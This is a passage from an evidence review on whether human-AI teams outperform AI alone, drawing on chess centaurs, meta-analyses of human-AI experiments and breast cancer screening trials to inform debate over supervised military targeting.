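# Do human-AI teams beat AI alone? Evidence from medicine, security screening, fraud detection and aviation, and what it implies for military targeting

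## The claim that supervised AI targets best, and how to test it

Military targeting means finding possible targets, judging whether each can lawfully be attacked, and directing force against those that can. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. In supervised targeting, AI finds or recommends targets, and a person approves each engagement or can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, treats this as the predominant definition, with variants in US Defense Department policy and elsewhere. However, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed the lack of any agreed meaning for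 the term.

Many people believe that supervised AI targets better than either unaided soldiers or autonomous weapons. This belief combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a person working with AI targets better than soldiers without it. The second is that the same pair targets better than the AI would if nobody could change its output. The first can be true while the second is false. No public trial has compared all three approaches in war, so support for the belief comes from argument, analogy and experience in fields such as medicine and aviation.

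### Centaur warfighting and its chess model

The best-known version of the claim comes from Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, Scharre (2015) took up the phrase "centaur warfighting", after the mythical half-human, half-horse. He was responding to a speech by Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, who had put human-machine teaming at the core of Pentagon strategy. Scharre wrote that such teaming would use "the unique advantages of people and machines" to gain a decisive edge on the battlefield.

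Scharre gives the reasoning behind this in a report quoted in Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea*. Automated systems are brittle because they follow their programming and cannot use common sense in situations it doesn't cover. A human overseer adds flexibility and acts as a fail-safe and moral compass, while the machine provides speed, reliability and precision. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* similarly predicts "faster, more accurate strategic decisions" from officers who work with AI, though it is about planning at higher headquarters rather than choosing individual targets.

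People usually cite chess as evidence for the harder half of the claim, that the team beats the machine. A news article that Scharre's think tank, the Center for a New American Security, reposted in 2015 describes two amateurs who used three personal computers to win a $20,000 tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. The article presents their win as a sign of the potential for people and machines to be "far more effective together than either would be alone".

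Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, had introduced the idea in 1998 with "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and proposes moves. "Freestyle" tournaments, open to any mix of people and programs, followed between 2005 and 2008. According to Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, the mixed teams outperformed the best humans and the best machines alone. But even at its height, the teams' lead over machines depended on how performance was measured. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, used a later engine to grade 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often their moves matched the grading engine's choice, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by the average size of their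 errors.

That advantage did not last. The longest record comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult engines. Figures from CCLA, an American correspondence league, show that draws rose from 26% of games in the first world championship final (1950–1953) to 93% in the thirtieth (2017–2019). In the thirty-second, only 17 of 136 games had a winner, and one last-placed player lost 13 of those. Edwards (2023), the champion of that event, recalled in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he had won earlier games with moves whose strength engines could not look far enough ahead to see. Within about two years, he wrote, neural-network engines had made such moves very hard to find. One of his own wins in the final came from a clerical error. During the next final, Uski (2023) counted 55 draws and no wins in *ICCF World Championship 33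 Final*; a month later there were nine wins, after one of the finalists had died. Ten players shared the title in that final, which a poster in the forum thread *ELO rating* said ended with 126 draws and no decisive games, presumably excluding those decided by the player's death.

The draws are indirect evidence, because no engine entered these finals by itself and well-played chess may tend toward a draw anyway. But the tallies do show that human skill has almost stopped separating one human-engine team from another. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of recent chess research, gives a reason to expect this. When the machine's choice is already much better than the person's, the person has few chances to improve it and still has chances to spoil it. People can then still add value through other tasks, such as selecting and tuning the engines. Choosing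 which engine to follow when two disagreed was once the human's main job in a centaur team, but Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) reported that a program now does it. Shoresh's own experiment also left that kind of choice to a program. It paired a program that imitates human play with a far stronger engine and found a high potential gain from using each where it had the advantage, but a trained network learned to spot those advantages with no person involved.

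*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the essayist Gwern's prediction that no useful human-machine combination will last more than ten years before the human becomes a liability. A commenter objected that chess, unlike most human work, has limited options and full information. Gwern replied that advocates of human-machine teams, or "centaurs", had been the ones to generalize from chess. Both have a point. A chess player and an engine see the same board, but an officer may hold contextual information, meaning relevant information that the AI lacks, such as word that a clinic has moved into a building. This difference favors the human in war. However, chess players always learn who won, while an officer may never get outcome feedback, the knowledge of whether a past decision was right. Without that feedback, people have little basis for learning when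 to overrule a machine.

### The case for machines alone

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued the opposing side. His paper "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems" argues that lethal autonomous systems could eventually behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers do. He bases this partly on expected technical advances and partly on a low estimate of how soldiers behave under the pressures of combat. He does not expect perfect machines, and has favored a moratorium until it is clear whether the humanitarian benefit is achievable. Because he compares machines with human soldiers throughout, his argument, if he is right, would show that AI alone beats humans alone but leave open how a supervised team would compare.

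Heller (2025), a professor of international law, comes closer to that question in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Heller would permit an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it can comply with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers. Heller thinks weapons may soon meet that standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. The legal scholar Marta Bo had objected that armies mostly pair people with machines, so comparing one against the other is irrelevant. Heller largely conceded this and proposed keeping humans in the loop only where we cannot trust the weapon.

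The rule is too coarse to settle the matter. A system that is right 95 times in 100 is trustworthy by many standards, but it still errs once in 20. Whether to keep a person depends on whether that person can catch the one error without overturning too many of the 19 correct answers.

Bo raised two further difficulties with the evidence. An AI that is accurate on test data may be less accurate in use, where cases differ from those in its training or testing, a problem known as distribution shift. Statistics on human targeting errors are also scarce, so there is no clear benchmark to compare the AI against. Heller answered that soldiers, too, train in conditions unlike combat, and pointed to psychological experiments on judgment under stress and to figures on how accurately soldiers shoot. The comparison with soldiers' training is a fair reply to the first point. The experiments and shooting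 figures are substitutes for the missing benchmark, because they measure only parts of targeting.

People also may not remain in charge of the teams. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect AI to direct groups of human fighters in important areas of future war. They call these teams minotaurs because the machine is the head and the humans are the body.

### Official and company statements, 2025–2026

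Reliability became a public dispute in 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the company would not knowingly supply a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk. He was judging the models available at the time. In the same statement, he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and allowed that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defense. Anthropic repeated the safety argument in a later statement, as the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply chain risk.

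According to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but insisted on access to Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon did not answer that the models were ready. "Human involvement" is a looser condition than human approval of each strike, because it includes a person activating a weapon and then leaving it to choose its targets.

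Pentagon policy has meanwhile moved toward more autonomy. A January 2026 memo promised an "AI-first" fighting force. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by early December officials had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Also in October, a congressional watchdog found that the department's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines (NPR, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

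Critics of supervision doubt that people can keep up. Witnesses at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace human checking (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that war might eventually move too fast for humans to manage. If so, a human could be supervising in name only, with no time to judge.

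### Measuring a team against its members

A human-AI team, in the broad sense, is any arrangement in which both a person and an AI system affect the decision. AI alone means that the system's output is the decision and nobody can change it. Augmentation occurs when the team does better than the human alone. Synergy is the stricter condition that the team does better than the human alone and also better than the AI alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi write P for performance on some measure, H for the human, A for the AI and H+A for the team:

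augmentation gain = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy gain = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Suppose a soldier alone classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, the AI alone classifies 90, and the two together classify 86. The augmentation gain over the soldier is 6, and the synergy gain over the AI is −4. An experimenter who never tested the AI alone would see only the improvement of 6. The soldier, the AI and the team must also classify the same images, because if the AI had clear daylight images and the soldier had murky ones, their scores would differ for reasons unrelated to skill. Across published experiments, teams have on average beaten the human alone but not the better of the two members.

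In the example, the team would get 86 answers right (90 + 4 − 8), fewer than the AI alone, if the soldier corrected 4 of the AI's 10 errors but wrongly overturned 8 of its 90 correct answers. More generally, if the AI is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *s* of its correct answers, the team beats the AI only when (1 − *a*) × *c* is larger than *a* × *s*. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, *c* must be more than nine times *s*. At 99%, it must be more than 99 times *s*.

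Two kinds of failure upset this balance. Automation bias is following a machine's output, or its lack of output, when other available information shows that the machine is wrong. This lowers *c*. Under-reliance is giving the machine's output less weight than its accuracy warrants, which tends to raise *s*. Training people to distrust the machine more may reduce automation bias but worsen under-reliance.

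A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which errors a team makes. Sensitivity is the share of true targets, such as tanks, tumors or frauds, that the team detects. Specificity is the share of non-targets that it correctly clears. A team can improve on one and get worse on the other. This matters in targeting because a missed target may go on to kill friendly troops, while a false alarm may lead to civilian deaths.

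The share of a system's flags that are correct depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that are true targets. If 500 of 1,000 vehicles are military, a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 450 military vehicles and 25 civilian ones, so about 95% of its flags are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 are military, the same system flags 18 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones, so about 27% of its flags are correct. A test with as many targets as non-targets can therefore make a system look far safer than it would be over a city.

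### Advice, triage and veto

How a team divides the decision limits which errors the person can correct. When the AI only advises, the human makes the whole decision and can catch both missed targets and false alarms, but can also introduce either. When the AI triages cases, it decides which ones people examine and how closely. This saves labor, but if the AI puts a target among the cases nobody examines, even skilled staff will miss it.

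With a veto, the AI proposes an action and the human can stop it but cannot start one. A veto can never raise sensitivity above the AI's own, because the human cannot add a target that the AI missed. It can raise specificity by sparing people and objects that the AI wrongly selected, but each mistaken veto rejects a true target. Supervised targeting often combines triage with a veto. Software picks a few candidates from thousands of objects, and an officer approves or rejects each one. In the chess centaur teams, the AI gave advice and the player could choose any legal move.

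## What the meta-analyses of human-AI experiments found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect and find conditions that raise or lower it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that had scored the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, the three scores needed to calculate synergy. The tasks were mostly civilian and often mundane, such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code, but the result is still the broadest available evidence on whether adding a person to an AI improves the outcome.

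### How Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the experiments

The researchers searched three databases for studies from January 2020 to June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, in English, and based on an original experiment in which a person and an AI system worked on a task together. It also had to give numerical scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough statistics to work out how widely the scores varied. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which yielded 370 effect sizes (measures of how far two of these arrangements differ).

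They measured effect size with Hedges' g, which is the team's average score minus the score it is compared with, divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely participants' scores spread around their average. A small correction adjusts g for experiments with few participants. In the earlier example, the team classifies 86 of 100 images correctly and the AI classifies 90. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, g is −0.5. If the standard deviation is 16, g is −0.25. A positive g means that the team did better. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Because g has no units, researchers can use it to pool results for accuracy, error rates and completion times, but they can't read it as a number of mistakes avoided.

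### Teams against each of their members

On average, the teams did worse than the better of their two members (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than humans alone (+0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74). The typical experiment therefore found augmentation without synergy. The averages change a great deal with which member was better alone, as these figures from Vaccaro and colleagues show:

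| Team compared with | All results (370) | AI better alone (249) | Human better alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better member | −0.23 | −0.54 | +0.46 |
| The human alone | +0.64 | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| The AI alone | +0.30 | −0.53 | +2.20 |

In the "AI better alone" column, the top and bottom rows show the same comparison, and their values (−0.54 and −0.53) differ only because of the statistical fitting. The same is true of +0.46 and +0.40 in the last column.

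The bottom row bears most directly on whether a supervised system beats an unsupervised one. Its overall figure of +0.30 favors teams, but the confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, which includes zero. The figure also combines opposite results, since adding a person helped enormously when the AI was the weaker member and did harm when it was the stronger. Applying this to targeting therefore requires knowing whether soldiers or software are better at the task, which is the benchmark Marta Bo said was missing.

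The comparison with "the better member" also relies on some hindsight. Experimenters can identify the better member after scoring both the human and the AI, but an armed force without such scores does not know which to choose. A team that usually performs somewhere between the two may then be a reasonable hedge, even if it rarely beats both.

However, human-AI teams beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy.

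### Fake hotel reviews and bird photographs

One experiment in the collection, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, shows that the same kind of AI help can have opposite results. Participants saw a case and the AI's prediction, and some also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. The interface, participant pool and AI accuracy stayed the same across several tasks.

In one task, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the human-AI team 69%. In another, participants classified images of birds. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the team 90%.

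Per 100 hotel reviews, the AI made 27 errors and the team made 31. Participants must therefore have introduced four more errors than they corrected. For instance, if they corrected 9 of the AI's 27 errors, they changed 13 of its 73 correct answers to wrong ones. Per 100 bird images, the AI also made 27 errors but the team made only 10, so participants must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors.

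Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits both results. Participants who scored 55% on an evenly mixed set of reviews, where guessing would score 50%, had little skill to help them notice the AI's mistakes. But this explanation is a hypothesis that the meta-analysis did not test directly. A person who is worse than the AI on average could still be good at the cases where it fails, for instance because they have contextual information. Few of these experiments gave participants such information, so they cannot show how much it would help.

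### Types of task and ways of working together

Average synergy also varied by the kind of task. It was −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose among set options or gave a number, and +0.19 in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as text or an image. The creation figure rests on only 34 effect sizes and is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creation leaves more room to share work, because a person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in the routine parts. Approving or rejecting a target is a decision task, so −0.27 is the relevant figure for supervised targeting. Drafting a campaign plan would be closer to creation.

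Designers often try to help people catch AI errors by showing an explanation of the AI's output or the AI's confidence in it. On average, neither made a significant difference to synergy. Synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It was −0.12 with confidence displays and −0.29 without them. Vaccaro and colleagues advised researchers to give these features less attention.

That advice may be too sweeping, because an average over all explanations mixes useful ones with useless ones. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyzes two experiments on text. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's performance at detecting deception, but they barely helped people classify sentiment, where they also contained little information that people did not already have. Confidence displays also vary in usefulness. In an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every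 AI was right 66% of the time, but the AIs differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this separation by AUC, a score that is 0.5 when confidence carries no information and 1 when the separation is perfect. The team's accuracy relative to its better member rose by about 2 percentage points with each 0.1 increase in AUC. A confidence figure on a targeting screen is therefore useful only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong.

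In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI offered input and a human made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to the person and the AI in advance:

- Physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of each patient and gave feedback on particular features, and the AI then produced the assessment. The combination was 93% accurate, against 75% for therapists and 87% for the AI.
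- An AI that had learned to predict human performance classified the images on which it expected to do better and passed the rest to a person. This reached 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- An AI summarized posts and people edited the summaries. The edited versions scored 5.5 out of 7, above the AI's 4.7 but below the 5.8 of people who wrote their own.

These experiments average +0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss. Still, in the first two, the team beat the AI even though the AI was better than the person. The therapists supplied information that went into the answer, and the people classifying images received only the cases that suited them. Neither group simply approved or rejected a finished answer.

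### How far the averages can be trusted

The main result is statistically robust. The synergy estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single effect size, experiment or paper was left out. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking or positive results, showed signs of it for augmentation but not for synergy. The augmentation estimate of +0.64 may therefore overstate how much AI helps people.

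But the average is a poor guide to any one system. Real differences between experiments, rather than chance in who took part, account for 97.7% of the variation among the synergy results. After allowing for chance, the effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average.

The type of AI accounts for some of this. Synergy averaged −0.59 with simpler statistical models and −0.02 with deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most modern image recognition. Synergy also rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to +0.11 in those published in 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues saw this trend as possible progress, but noted that it was slow compared with the progress of AI itself.

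The experiments were also very unlike work in a military operations room. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, recorded how each experiment in the 74 papers worked. All 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online settings in which people did one task at a time, and 332 came from a single session. Only two came from a veto design, in which a person watches a machine that will act unless the person stops it, so the meta-analysis is mainly about AI advice.

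A referee for Nature Human Behaviour raised a different objection to an early version of Vaccaro and colleagues' paper. According to the journal's *Peer Review Information*, the referee argued that people insist on human involvement in high-stakes work because they fear rare failures, which average performance does not capture. The referee wrote that an error rate of 1% or even 0.1% can cripple a software system. The editors asked for a response, and in the published article Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping people in the process may be worthwhile if they reduce rare but very serious errors, even where the AI is more accurate on average.

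The objection matters for targeting, where one strike on a hospital can outweigh many correct identifications. But it shows only that average accuracy is the wrong test, not that human reviewers catch the rare disasters. A reviewer who has seen a long run of correct answers may struggle to notice a wrong one.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger and colleagues think the discouraging average result comes partly from how researchers ran the experiments. The typical participant had no practice, answered about 30 questions and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

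The group estimated synergy again with a statistical method that also adjusts for possible publication bias:

| Conditions | Average synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Across all experiments, the evidence that feedback makes a difference is weak. Berger and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 2.36, meaning that the data are a little over twice as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it makes none. Among experiments with explanations, the Bayes factor is 21, which is strong by the usual standards. They interpret this to mean that an explanation helps mainly when people can check it against results and so learn when to trust the AI.

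Even the stronger result warrants caution. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. No experiment in the collection deliberately varied feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in ways that also favored teams. When Berger and colleagues added other features of the experiments to the analysis one at a time, the direction of the effect held, but such checks cannot rule out the influence of features that nobody recorded. They also count 172 effect sizes with explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues count 142 among the same 370. This mismatch could matter when one group has only 24. Berger and colleagues call their results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

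If they are right, the lesson for war is mixed. Armed forces could give officers feedback in training, using images whose contents they know. Officers get much less feedback in operations, and Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. The experiments without feedback, which had worse results, may therefore be closer to combat.

### Experiments with generative AI

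The 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older systems that classify or predict. Vaccaro and colleagues hoped that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, would do better because it suits creation tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) tested this in *AutoAnalysis*, which introduced a meta-analysis of generative AI that updates itself as new papers appear. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the 2024 collection.

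Teams again beat humans alone (+0.53) but fell short of the better of the human or AI alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20 but remained significant. The rise between 2020 and 2023 has therefore not led to clear synergy with newer systems, although the two collections of experiments differ too much to form a single trend.

The synergy figure comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the new rules required a comparison only between the team and the human alone, and few experiments also tested the AI by itself. Most research on generative AI therefore cannot show whether the person contributed anything. In the experiments that did test the AI alone, teams gained most over humans alone when the AI outperformed the human, as before.

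Dividing the labor between humans and AI was associated with greater synergy and larger gains over humans alone. The three early experiments had pointed the same way on synergy, but their gains over humans alone were smaller than those in the other experiments (+0.16 against +0.64). Explanations were also associated with larger gains over humans alone, a link the 2024 analysis had not found. Both findings are exploratory because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features separately without correcting for the number of tests.

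AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting numbers. A model from a different developer checked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched the agents' on 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different developers can make similar errors. They did the human checks themselves, on equally small samples.

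Reviews limited to medicine found similar results. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered clinicians who used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and found only ten eligible studies. Clinicians with a model scored 4.9 percentage points higher on composite measures of diagnosis and management than clinicians without one. But that average came from two studies, and the likely result of a further study ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, the team did not consistently beat it. Liu and colleagues analyzed 52 clinical studies of medical AI more generally and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that teams rarely beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. According to their abstract, which the health forum HIFA reposted,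 junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Teams also gained more when clinicians viewed the case and the AI's output together than when they first made their own judgment.

Reviews that count how many studies report a benefit can give a more favorable impression of human-AI teams. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits for such teams. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. A reported benefit can also mean only that the team outperformed a clinician working without AI.

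The best recent evidence for synergy comes from a study in which people could converse with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, alone and with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o 71%, but people working with GPT-4o outperformed both. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. This is an exception to the rule that pairing a person with a stronger AI lowers its performance. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models make fewer errors for a person to correct.

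Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law-school admission questions. Some received the AI's advice with an explanation but could not ask it anything. On average, these teams also did better than either the person or the AI alone, though on the admission questions the advantage disappeared when Riedl and Weidmann estimated how it would extend to new questions. The gains came almost entirely from people accepting the AI's answer when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

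An officer who receives a recommended target with a short justification, and cannot question the system further, is in much the same position. Feedback may not be enough to fix this. Berger and colleagues list Bansal and colleagues' experiment among the ten that told participants the right answers as they went along.

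## Breast cancer screening: trials of AI with radiologists

Breast cancer screening has much of what the laboratory experiments lacked. Trained professionals make decisions that affect real patients, and only about 5 to 10 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer. Since 2021, researchers in Sweden, Germany, Spain and Scotland have studied AI in working screening programs that together served more than 600,000 women. Most of these studies compare radiologists who have AI with radiologists who don't, so they measure augmentation. A few also contain figures that show what the radiologists added to the AI.

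### Double reading, consensus and recall

In many European programs, two radiologists examine each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, in a practice called double reading. If both see nothing suspicious, the woman receives a letter saying so. If either flags the image, it usually goes to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more imaging. British programs call a similar step arbitration. Doctors take a tissue sample only if the new images also look suspicious.

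The second reader matters because radiologists often disagree. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that in Norway, one of the two readers had scored the image as negative in 23% of screen-detected cancers. Radiologists then remove many false alarms in consensus discussions, but they also make errors. Women whose images they had discussed and dismissed were more likely to have cancer later than women whom both readers had cleared from the start.

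An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round is due. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram in hindsight, while others appeared or grew afterward. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Researchers must wait two years or more to count them, and can't measure a program's sensitivity until then because they don't know how many cancers it missed.

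A false alarm in screening leads to worry and more tests, and the later tests usually correct it. Nothing comparable corrects a mistaken strike.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomized trial of AI in breast screening. Software randomly assigned each of 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) described the procedure and reported on the first 80,000 women.

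The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI could also mark suspicious spots, and radiologists looked at the images without these marks before viewing them. They then decided whether to recall the woman, with the option of a consensus meeting. They were told to recall women in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

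The AI therefore both triaged mammograms and advised radiologists, but it never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to bias their judgment, expecting low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers.

The full results came from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

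| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant. It also held for invasive cancers alone, so it does not come only from finding more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do harm. The difference in interval cancers is less certain. Scimex's *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses* reports a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and it did.

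In the interim analysis, radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (46,345 versus 83,231). Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved.

MASAI thus shows that AI with one or two radiologists does at least as well as two radiologists without it. Lång and colleagues concluded from the unchanged rate of false alarms that it is important to leave the final decision to radiologists, but the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it could not test what would happen without them.

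The trial's figures allow a rough comparison with AI alone. Among the 2,875 women with an AI score of 10, radiologists recalled 416, of whom 208 had cancer. Suppose the clinic had instead used the AI's ranking alone to recall the 490 women with the highest scores. It would have found the 136 cancers that the trial confirmed in this group, plus any undetected cancers among the 301 of these women whom radiologists did not recall. To match the radiologists' 208, nearly a quarter of those 301 women would need to have had undetected cancer, which is unlikely given how few interval cancers the trial later found. The radiologists therefore very probably picked out cancers among the women with a score of 10 better than the AI's ranking did. They had the AI's scores and marks to help them, so this is evidence of synergy, at least with the software used in 2021 and 2022.

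### ScreenTrustCAD and the meaning of "AI alone"

In the ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged an image, it went to a consensus discussion between two radiologists. The researchers could then work out which women each combination of readers would have sent to that discussion, and what happened to those women. They reported results for two radiologists, for combinations of radiologists and AI, and for what they called single reading by AI.

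| First readers | Flagged per 1,000 | Recalled per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 73.8 | 29.3 | 4.5 |
| One radiologist and AI | 89.5 | 28.0 | 4.7 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 108.0 | 30.9 | 4.8 |
| AI | 56.9 | 15.5 | 4.4 |

In the last row, the AI and human reviewers together found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. The AI flagged 3,162 women, and people decided in consensus discussions to recall only 861 of them. Without that human step, a clinic using the AI at the same setting would have recalled all 3,162, almost twice as many as the 1,629 recalled under ordinary double reading.

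It is an imperfect test even of that arrangement, because the radiologists in the discussion knew whether their colleagues had flagged the image. If only the AI had flagged it, they knew that two radiologists had found nothing, and Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to dismiss the flag. In a clinic where the AI was the only first reader, the panel would not have this information, so it might recall more women and find more cancers.

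Dembrower and colleagues also set the AI's threshold for use with a radiologist rather than alone, so that one radiologist and the AI would together find slightly more cancers than two radiologists. With a higher threshold, an unsupervised AI would raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers, and the published totals do not show how many more. Lunit, which makes the software, helped fund the study.

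The case for combining readers is stronger. Of the 269 cancers, 19 were flagged only by the AI and 23 only by the radiologists. Adding a reader that makes different mistakes raises sensitivity, and the consensus discussion then limits the extra false alarms. One radiologist with AI produced 21% more flags than two radiologists, but 4% fewer recalls.

A smaller German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), tested a different AI system on 15,356 women and found much the same. Of the 115 cancers that any reader found, a single radiologist flagged 88 on average, the AI 102, two radiologists 105, and one radiologist with AI 111. Human reviewers again checked the AI's flags, reducing 1,223 flags to 424 recalls. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a relatively low-risk type. The 13 cancers the AI missed included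 four that were "triple-negative", an aggressive type. Counting cancers without regard to type can therefore overstate the AI's contribution relative to the radiologists'.

*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which AI and radiologists had disagreed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that radiologists missed. The sample is small and was selected for disagreement, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such cases occur.

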